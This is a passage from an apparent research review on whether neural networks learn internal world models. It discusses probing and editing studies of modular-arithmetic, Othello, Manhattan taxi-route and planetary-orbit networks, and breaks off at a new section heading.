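Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this. They re-examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and trained hundreds more. In both kinds of transformer, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to the hidden units' nonlinear function for each frequency, as they would if the network had simply added the two arrows. A plain network that received the numbers side by side kept them separate, using four dimensions. This four-dimensional arrangement can be flattened into the two-dimensional one, and all the networks ended with roughly a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore regard the networks as using versions of one method.

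This is convincing evidence against a sharp division between clock and pizza transformers. But the architecture affected how the plain network began its calculation, and it may also affect how many circles a network uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that plain networks with one hidden layer used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers (56 for addition modulo 113), while one-layer transformers used far fewer. Whether two networks have learned "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the description is. The more important finding for this report is that plain networks also found circles, so attention is not necessary for this abstraction.

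*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking, periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a transformer had reduced modular multiplication to addition. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 4, a network can add their exponents, 2 and 4, to get 6. The powers repeat after six steps, so 3⁶ equals 3⁰ and the answer is 1. Multiplication had at first seemed to require a much messier method than addition, but the complicated pattern became simple once researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size.

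### Features the next prediction does not need

Othello networks represent even discs that don't affect which moves are legal next. This is puzzling because the training objective scores only next-token predictions. The theorem on belief states covers recurrent networks, not transformers, so it doesn't explain this result.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) identify three ways training can produce a feature at a given position in the sequence. First, the feature may improve the prediction at that position. Second, later positions may use the feature through attention, so errors in their predictions also adjust the weights that produced it. Rofin and colleagues call this pre-caching. Third, a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation useful at one position also happens at others.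 They call this circuit sharing.

They retraced the training of an Othello network and estimated how much each of the three contributed to its representation of the board. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals in arbitrary units, and positive values mean that the contribution helped the feature form.

| Source of the feature | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
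|---|---|---|
| Prediction at the same position | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The immediate prediction made no clear contribution for squares that don't matter to the next move, but the other two sources did. Linear probes were also less accurate on these squares than on the ones that matter, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Rofin and colleagues suggest that this explains why other researchers have found the model's representation of the Othello board fragile when different positions allow the same next moves.

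Some abilities depend on pre-caching, which means computing features at one token that help predict later ones. In one artificial task, the network had to find the token that most often followed the letter A. This takes two attention steps, and the first doesn't help predict the next token. Networks failed to learn the task when the researchers prevented errors at later tokens from adjusting activity at earlier ones. The same restriction made small language models trained on children's stories much worse at predicting text, with a loss of 3.29 instead of 2.53, but hardly affected how well probes could read parts of speech and other simple syntax. Training a network to predict one token at a time can therefore produce features that help with later tokens, but the network represents them less reliably than features the objective rewards directly.

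### What small worlds leave open

These experiments show that general-purpose networks can form abstractions and parts of submodels, but they don't show how often large language models do so, partly because the training data are unusually favourable. When Li and colleagues trained their Othello network on about 140,000 championship games instead of 20 million random ones, its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe was wrong about 9.4% of squares instead of 1.7%. The two sets of games differ in strategy as well as number, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. But it shows that the same architecture can represent the board much less accurately when the data change.

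The size of a network relative to what it has to model may also matter. The Othello network has 25 million weights for a single board game, which is enough room for thousands of narrow rules. A language model has many more weights but also far more to model, which might force it to find more general procedures or leave it with rougher ones.

Researchers could check these networks against the known state of the world, but their first guesses about colours, cells and multiplication still missed simple structure. Ordinary text has no complete list of hidden states to check against. A language model that adds correctly might use circular representations of numbers, memorised sums or both, and experiments on small networks can't show which.

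## The Manhattan taxi study: does a wrong turn mean there is no map?

Researchers can know a street map as completely as a game board, but a map has far more places. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. The networks gave nearly perfect directions, but Vafa and colleagues concluded from the mistakes that the networks had not learned the map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of one of these networks and found an accurate map. The two groups disagree mostly because they measured different things.

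### The rides and the automaton behind them

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each ride in their data lists a starting intersection, a destination, a series of moves such as N or SW, and an end marker. An intersection has at most one street in each of eight compass directions, so a move from a known intersection can lead to only one place. The data contain no coordinates or list of streets.

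The process behind such data is a finite automaton, a finite set of states with a fixed rule for moving between them. For each state and token, the rule either gives the next state or marks the token as invalid. Here a state consists of the current intersection and the destination, because a ride may end only at its destination. That makes 4,580² states, or about 21 million, plus one for finished rides.

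The researchers generated three sets of rides. In the first, every ride took the shortest route between the pick-up and drop-off points of a real taxi trip. For the second, they added random delays to the streets, so the same trip could follow different routes. The third consisted of random walks, which took any available street at each intersection. The network trained on the first set had 89 million weights, and the networks trained on the other two had 1.5 billion each.

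On trips outside the training data, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

### Legal moves without a model

Such scores can mislead. In cumulative Connect-4, for example, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is choosing a full column. Suppose the board has 1,000 rows and a program picks a column uniformly at random each turn, without keeping a record of earlier moves. It has no model of the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

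Only longer sequences of moves reveal what the program is missing. If one board has 990 discs in the first column and another has 995, five more discs can go into that column on either board, but a sixth is legal only on the first. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some sequence of moves is legal from only one of them. But that sequence may be long, so a test of single moves can miss the difference.

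Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two measures. The first, compression, uses pairs of routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, such as going north then east or east then north around a block. Any continuation that is valid after one route is also valid after the other. The network counted as accepting a continuation if it gave every move a probability above 1%. For each pair, the researchers sampled 30 continuations that the network accepted after the first route and checked whether it also accepted them after the second. A pair failed if the network rejected any of them, and the score is the share of pairs that passed.

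The second measure, distinction, compares routes that lead to different states. A continuation distinguishes two routes if it is valid after the first and invalid after the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the network treats this way that actually distinguish the routes. The program for cumulative Connect-4 has a recall of zero because it treats every board the same.

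| Training rides | Legal next moves | Location read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks did very well on the two older tests, but the new measures showed clear differences between them. Even the random-walk network failed half the compression tests, though it passed every time when the researchers compared only the next move after each route.

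Compression is a demanding test, however. Suppose each of the 30 continuations has 80 moves, and the network wrongly rejects each move with an independent probability of 1 in 3,000. A pair would then pass only about 45% of the time. The scores also depend on the threshold for accepting a move. Lowering it from 1% to one in a million raised the random-walk network's compression score to 0.99 but reduced its distinction recall to 0.11, because the network then also accepted many invalid moves.

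### Impossible streets and failed detours

Vafa and colleagues had the random-walk network generate rides between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then drew the streets those rides would need. Their program added the real street for each legal move and a false street of limited length for each illegal one, choosing the false street that let as many later moves as possible fit the map. The finished map had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that could exist only as flyovers.

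As a control, the researchers took valid rides and randomly changed moves at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those rides was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not random. But the control doesn't rule out that the network has an accurate map and mistakes its location. A driver with a perfect map who mistakes one corner for another will make turns that suit the wrong corner. Anyone who draws those turns starting from the driver's actual corner will also get impossible streets.

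The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the networks' moves with random legal ones. When they replaced 1% of moves, the shortest-path network's share of valid rides fell from 99% to 69%. It fell to 8% when they replaced 10%, and to zero at 50%. The random-walk network still completed 97% of rides when half the moves were random, and 74% when three quarters were. That 74% fell to 51% when each replacement was the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

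Results were similar in other domains. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained two Othello networks. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, solved every seating puzzle for three people when the clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it judged further clues the same way for both sets in only 21% of cases.

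Vafa and colleagues concluded that their taxi networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) told the public that a model could give near-perfect directions without having formed an accurate internal map. This is a stronger claim than the researchers' own, because they had tested mainly the networks' outputs.

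### A map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues looked for the map in the random-walk network. They averaged its activity over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction in activity space per intersection. They then inferred the taxi's location during a new ride by finding the average closest to the current activity. For 99.6% of intersections, this inference was right on at least 90% of visits.

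They then tested whether the network used these directions. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. After the taxi arrived at one, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the network's activity and added the direction for the other. The network's next move was right for the other intersection in 93% of 200 test cases. This never happened without the edit, and it happened 8% of the time with the direction of a random intersection.

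A map must include the streets between locations as well as the locations themselves. Beckmann and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of the eight moves to predict, from the network's activity, which intersection the move would lead to. They fitted the probes on three quarters of the intersections and tested them on the rest, so a probe could not have memorised the streets it was tested on. The probes predicted the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers.

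In a second test, the researchers inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which other intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. This is better evidence of a submodel than the Othello experiments provide, because it concerns both the states and how one leads to the next.

The network keeps a running estimate of its location and updates it from recent positions, rather than recomputing it from the whole ride. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the record of earlier locations reduced the accuracy of the location reading from 99.8% to 14.8%, whereas erasing the earlier moves left it at 99.0%.

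To find its destination, the taxi also needs a sense of direction. Beckmann and colleagues identified a plane in the network's activity space where the angle corresponds to the compass bearing of the destination, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they set this angle to a bearing of their choice, the taxi headed roughly that way. When they removed the plane, at least 99.5% of moves remained legal, but the share of rides that reached a distant destination fell from 94% to 23%. Knowledge of the streets and a sense of direction are thus separate parts of the network.

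### How a good map produces wrong turns

The network stores its 4,516 intersections in superposition, as overlapping directions that can interfere with each other. About 244 dimensions contain 90% of the variation among these directions, and the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 48 degrees. If the signal for the true location has a strength of 500, a neighbour at that angle will score about 335 through overlap alone, which leaves a margin of 165. If the signal weakens to 170, the margin shrinks to about 56. Beckmann and colleagues measured typical noise of about that size or more, so a wrong intersection can easily score higher than the true one.

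Many such confusions are harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. A model that mistakes one intersection for another may still make a legal turn, and can then use its record of recent positions to correct the error. Problems arise when the signal for the right intersection is so weak that the signal for a quite different one is stronger. In about half of the illegal moves, a wrong intersection had the strongest signal. In another quarter, the right intersection had the strongest signal, but signals for others still made an illegal move likely.

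The signal weakens mostly in situations that training hardly covered. The destination was typically 32 moves away in the rides used to draw the map, but only 9 in the training data. States in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go accounted for 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the test rides, but 57% of the test's illegal moves. Repeated detours also lead to such states, because the least likely legal move usually takes the taxi away from its destination.

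The researchers tested this explanation by adding the direction for the true intersection after every move. The results below come from their own runs of the tests.

| Test | Unedited network | With a stronger position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with only legal moves | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The edit removed about two thirds of the rides with illegal moves but only about a quarter of the detour failures. Weak position signals therefore explain the impossible streets well but the detour failures less completely, at least at the edit strength tested. The edit supplied the correct location from outside, so it shows that the rest of the network can use a clear signal, but the unedited network still fails to produce one reliably.

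Beckmann and colleagues also dispute what the compression score measures. They examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test, and in every pair the network's activity indicated the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. In another experiment, they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination farther away. The score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the location readings stayed almost perfect. Most failures therefore arise later in the ride, after the network has correctly located the end of both routes.

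Researchers can also measure compression inside a network. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) divides the number of units that two prompts both activate by the number that at least one of them activates. If two prompts that lead to the same state activate 40 and 50 units and share 30 of them, the score is 30/60, or 0.5. Such a measure can test whether a network merges equivalent histories without also testing how well it handles the next 80 moves.

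### What remains of the first conclusion

Vafa and colleagues defined recovery of the automaton by a network's outputs, which must include all valid sequences and no invalid ones. The random-walk network still fails by that definition, and this matters to anyone who wants directions from it. But it was a mistake to infer from these failures that its internal map is incoherent. A network can have a map without reliably tracking its position on it, and behavioural tests alone can't distinguish this from having a bad map.

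The first conclusion holds up much better for the networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same internal tests to all three.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where position edits usually worked | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
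| Held-out streets recovered | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success with adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The shortest-path networks represented direction in a usable way but had only fragments of a map. They contained some information about location. In a separate comparison on the first network, a trained linear probe identified the current intersection 92% of the time, and the method of averages identified it 54% of the time. But edits along the probe's directions moved the taxi as intended in only about a fifth of cases, and edits along the averages did so in about a third.

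The noisy-shortest-path network is the most informative comparison because it was the same size as the random-walk network and was trained on more tokens in total, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion. Its training data contained only a third as many different rides, but the kind of ride probably mattered most. A driver who always takes efficient routes never has to recover from a wrong turn and may rarely use many of the streets.

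*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast on a much smaller scale. The researchers trained transformers on 4 × 4 grids whose squares had new names in every sequence, so a network had to build each map from the walk it had just read. A network trained on random walks formed a code for grid coordinates by its eighth layer. From that layer on, it could complete loops of up to 12 steps even after the researchers erased its activity for all earlier directions. Networks trained to find shortest paths depended on those directions in every layer.

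One of the shortest-path networks was always right on its own task, but on a 5 × 5 grid it found only 3.6% of routes from one edge to the opposite one. The random-walk network's next steps on such grids were 98.3% accurate. The shortest-path networks learned only from errors in the route, not errors in the walk that preceded it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

These results count against the third premise of the argument for self-made abstractions, that the easiest way to predict well is to represent the structure behind the data. The network trained on shortest paths through Manhattan predicted rides of that kind almost perfectly, evidently without forming an accurate map. The network trained on random walks did form one, though its architecture was equally generic and it had no built-in knowledge of streets. Whether the premise holds depends on whether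 shortcuts are enough to predict the data well.

### Training a network to predict its own next state

The training objective is another possible remedy. A transformer can look up any earlier token, so ordinary training doesn't require it to keep a complete summary of the ride at each step. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added a second task that does. A small extra network receives the transformer's final-layer activity hₜ and the next token xₜ₊₁, and predicts the activity that will follow:

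ĥₜ₊₁ = hₜ + g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁).

Training penalises the difference between this prediction and the actual hₜ₊₁, in addition to the usual loss on tokens. It adjusts both the transformer and the function g to reduce this penalty, which favours transformer activity that changes predictably with each move. After training, the transformer runs without g.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, hₜ contains everything from the past that matters for predicting the future. This is because hₜ gives the probabilities of the next token, hₜ and that token together give hₜ₊₁, and the same steps then repeat from there. With a generic added bias, transformers can thus have the kind of guarantee that Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem gives for recurrent networks.

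On the random-walk rides, the new objective raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and success with random detours from 85% to 95%. It also cut the effective number of dimensions in the final layer's activity from 160 to 53. But a network that simply predicted several future tokens at once also reached 95% on detours and had 58 effective dimensions, although its compression score was 0.64. Teoh and colleagues also used easier tests than the first study. They limited destinations to at most 50 moves away so that failures of long-range planning would not be mistaken for errors in the map.

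When Beckmann and colleagues tested the same networks with the original procedures, the gains in behaviour were much smaller. Compression rose from 0.523 to 0.556, and success with adversarial detours rose from 77.5% to 78.5%. The internal map improved more, as the share of held-out streets recovered rose from 81.9% to 94.8%. The network also got its location wrong on fewer steps, 0.24% instead of 0.56%, but it recovered from these errors within five moves 77% of the time, down from 91%.

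The comparison between network sizes shows that having a map is different from using it well. The small network trained in the ordinary way had 88 million weights and a less complete record of the streets than the original random-walk network, which had 1.5 billion. Yet it got its location wrong about a third as often and succeeded on adversarial detours 77.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the larger network. It had also trained on the same rides six times instead of once, which may account for much of the difference.

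## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's law

The taxi networks were tested only on rides through Manhattan, the task they had trained on. A good model of a world should also help with new tasks. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Kepler's ellipses predict a planet's position very accurately but don't explain the motion or apply to other kinds of problem. Isaac Newton later derived them from laws of motion and gravitation, which do both. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict orbits and tested whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics.

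### What a network learns from a few examples

Their test, the inductive bias probe, measures how a network extrapolates from a few examples. The researchers invent many small tasks in which the answer depends only on the hidden state. For each task, they fine-tune a copy of the network by training it briefly on the new examples, then compare its answers on other inputs. If the network works from the hidden state, it should give the same answer whenever the state is the same. Unlike an ordinary probe, this test uses only the network's outputs.

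For example, suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line and can step right (R) or left (L). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, and RR ends at position 3. Each task labels every position 0 or 1 by a coin flip. Suppose that the fine-tuned networks give these answers on four tasks:

| Sequence | Final position | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
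| RRL | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RR | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first measure, respecting state, is how often inputs with the same state get the same answer. R and RRL agree on three of the four tasks, which gives 0.75. The second, distinguishing state, is how often inputs with different states get different answers. R and RR differ on one task, and RRL and RR differ on two, which gives 3/8, or 0.375. A perfect network would average 0.5 on this measure, because two coin flips differ half the time.

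Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that a perfect network scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0. On a linear scale, the example scores 0.5 for respecting state and 0.75 for distinguishing it. Both measures are needed because a network that always output 1 would respect state perfectly without distinguishing anything.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the planets and their star at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the average distance between the Earth and the Sun), into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was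 about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had not moved.

In Newton's mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were weighted sums of these quantities. They compared it with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

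The researchers also tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces along the orbits in our solar system, the network predicted the remaining forces poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of test points, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search found Newton's law every time when it was given an oracle's predictions instead.

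Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, and the first of the two above doesn't include distance. A simpler explanation is that no short formula fit the network's predictions, so the search returned whichever formula fit each sample best.

The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the mass hardly affects the planet's orbit, so it is nearly impossible to infer from these data. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses in a system are constant, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal both masses. The formula for its force predictions was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

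In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three leading language models of 2025 the paths of five planets, with the true force at 10 of the 450 positions on each path. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor. Such models are trained on a great deal of text about Newton's law, so a network that fails this kind of test may have learned the law but not applied it.

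### Lines, boards and legal moves

Vafa and colleagues applied the same test to networks trained on walks along a line and on Othello games. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares the first task to listening to a frog call out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves along a row of lily pads. They tested a simple recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory), a transformer, and two state-space models, Mamba and Mamba-2, which, like recurrent networks, carry a running summary from one token to the next. After training, every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

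The networks did well on the inductive bias probe when the line had two or three positions and did worse as the line got longer. The table shows the scores for a line of five positions and for Othello. In each cell, the first number is for a network that learned the small tasks from random weights, and the second is for one that had first learned to predict moves.

| Network | Line: respects state | Line: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
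|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

Training on moves made every network's predictions more consistent with the position on the line, though none scored close to perfect. The transformer scored lowest on this task, perhaps because it is the only one that can work without a running summary. In Othello, training on moves made every network worse at distinguishing boards.

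Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards by which moves are legal next. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones. All five networks showed this gap, both in Othello and on the line, where the three middle positions allow the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to draw the whole board, the incorrect drawings often had exactly the same legal moves as the correct boards. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that an Othello network represented squares more weakly when they were irrelevant to the next move.

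The networks had nevertheless learned something reusable about the board. On the new task of saying which colour had more discs, a transformer first trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Earlier training on moves helped all five networks on this task and on two similar ones. Random labels are a harsher test, because a network that represents each square separately tends to give similar boards similar answers, which lowers its score for distinguishing them. But this doesn't explain why the transformer scored only 0.70 for respecting state, since identical boards should always get identical answers.

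The scores also depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. With 10 examples per task instead of 100, the transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it. With 500 examples, the scores were 0.58 and 0.85.

### Seven thousand unrelated tokens

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens, dividing each coordinate into bins and giving each bin its own token. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers that starts out random, so before training, the lists for neighbouring bins are no more alike than the lists for bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Networks trained on modular addition had overcome the same difficulty by arranging 113 numbers around circles, but the orbit network had to arrange 7,000 tokens for each coordinate.

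It succeeded only partly. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the published network's token representations, and the probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. Over a range of 100 AU, that corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. The network must have had more precise information in some other form, because it predicted positions far more accurately than that. But gravity depends on distance, which is hard to compute from such a distorted map.

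To find out when a good map forms, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on waves whose height they had divided into V tokens. With D tokens of training data, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins thus multiplies the unexplained share of the variation by about 2.5, and offsetting this takes about 2.2 times as much data. In larger experiments, extra data helped less and less, so using fewer bins was the most effective remedy.

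The choice of tokens is therefore part of a network's inductive bias. If the input is a plain number, a small change in position causes a small change in the network's activity from the start. Separate tokens discard the information about which positions are close together, so the network has to learn it from the data. *The Galaxy's Guide to the Tokenizer* (2026) raises a related concern that a representation designed to reproduce images of galaxies may discard information that scientists need.

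### Ellipses or forces

Liu and colleagues next trained transformers on plain coordinates in a simpler world where one planet orbits a fixed star of constant mass. At first, small errors accumulated as a network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the predicted planet often fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the networks much better at correcting these errors. With the best amount of noise, they predicted orbits more accurately than the best token-based networks at every amount of data tested. Without noise, they could do worse than the token-based networks when data were plentiful, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had found that tokens worked better.

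The third change was to limit how far back the network could look. Newton's laws determine a planet's acceleration from its current position, so its last two positions are enough to predict the next one. In units where the star's pull at distance 1 is 1, and for short time steps Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² r(t)/|r(t)|³.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a step of 0.2. Without gravity, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity moves it 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places.

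Liu and colleagues trained networks that could see different numbers of positions and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. One was the gravitational force, and the other was the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse. The approximate R² values were:

| Quantity | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

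As the window grew between these extremes, the ellipse became easier to read and the force became harder to read. Liu and colleagues conclude that networks learn a Newtonian model when the window is short and a Keplerian model when it is long.

This conclusion rests only on linear probes. Liu and colleagues didn't change the represented force or ellipse to see whether the predictions changed with it, and they didn't repeat the fine-tuning test that the original network had failed. Also, when the star's mass is constant, the force depends only on the planet's current position, which every network receives as input. On wide orbits, a probe can even use the formula above to calculate the force by adding and subtracting three successive positions. This calculation can't explain the whole result, because it fails when a planet swings closely around the star within one step, and it doesn't give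 the overall strength of the force, which the probes also recovered. So the short-window network seems to represent force, but it isn't clear that it would use force in a new task.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) did run a fine-tuning test in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, on networks that still used 7,000 bins. They fine-tuned each network on 25 true forces per orbit, then compared the force directions it predicted with the true ones. The average cosine between them, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.34 for an ordinary network. It was 0.54 for a network that predicted movement relative to the star and also learned to predict how its own representation of each body would change. But it was only 0.28 for a network that had learned to predict forces during its original training. These results come from one training run per design.

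Improving a model's forecasts didn't necessarily improve its representation of forces either. When Christou and colleagues added a component that compares pairs of bodies, the mean squared error of the forecasts fell from 0.203 to 0.063 AU², but a linear probe for acceleration was no more accurate than before.

### General biases chosen with the answer in mind

Liu and colleagues' three changes (continuous coordinates, noisy training data and a short window) contain very little physics. They would suit many processes, and none includes an inverse-square law or the concept of mass. By contrast, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation in 2023 with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. In that respect, Liu and colleagues' result supports the view that generic biases can be enough for a network to form the right abstraction.

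But the experimenters knew which abstraction they wanted. They chose a window of two positions because Newton's equation needs exactly two. Networks with longer windows made more accurate predictions and were less sensitive to noise, so a researcher who had never heard of Newton and kept the most accurate network would have chosen one that modelled orbits as ellipses. This is a problem for premise 3 of the argument for self-made abstractions, because here the pressure to predict well favoured a model without forces.

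The abstract of the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* goes further, claiming that without such biases "it is impossible to learn" the law. The experiments don't establish this, because they cover only one simple kind of motion. Liu's blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* suggests that more varied tasks might also lead a network to Newton's laws. Ellipses work for planets but not for chaotic systems, and Newton's laws cover both. The data would then push the network toward Newton's laws, as the short window did here.

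### A wrong model or a different one

Liu argues that several world models can be equally good for a narrow task. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, for instance by extending its curve.

This argument is especially strong for planets, because ellipses were exactly right in both sets of experiments. Vafa and colleagues ignored the pull between planets and calculated each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Newton's description of these data is also no shorter. If the star's mass is known, an ellipse requires four numbers, for its size, elongation, orientation and the planet's starting point. Newton's laws also require four, for the planet's initial position and velocity. Newton's laws have the advantage of applying to other kinds of motion too, but the training data didn't include any.

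Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, counts a pattern as real if describing it takes less space than listing the data and it supports predictions much better than chance. This criterion doesn't depend on Newton's law. An ellipse meets it, since four numbers replace the 200 coordinates of a path in Liu and colleagues' data. A network that fits ellipses therefore has a correct model of these orbits, but not a model of gravity.

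The difference would matter if something disturbed the planet, such as a brief push from a rocket engine. A network that worked from forces and the last two positions could predict correctly again once it had seen two positions after the push. A network that fitted one ellipse to the last 100 positions would be combining parts of two different orbits. If a second massive star came close, no single ellipse would fit. The Keplerian model is valid only in some states of the world, which is what Li, Viégas and Wattenberg mean by a local model.

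This defence doesn't clearly extend to the original orbit network. Liu and colleagues found ellipses in their own networks, which received plain coordinates, but didn't look for them in the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on tokens. Two nearly identical states have nearly identical ellipses, so a network that generalized from ellipses should have given them similar answers, but the token-trained network often didn't. That network may be closer to what Freeborn calls "fractured understanding", in which a network relies on many fragments that each work locally instead of a few reusable principles.

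## Experiments that remove architectural structure or vary the data

What the taxi and orbit networks learned depended heavily on their training data, but many of those comparisons changed several things at once. To find out where an abstraction comes from, researchers need to keep the task fixed and change only the data or only the architecture. Li and Webb did both with a very simple rule, and others have made similar comparisons with images and language.

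### A rule about which token repeats

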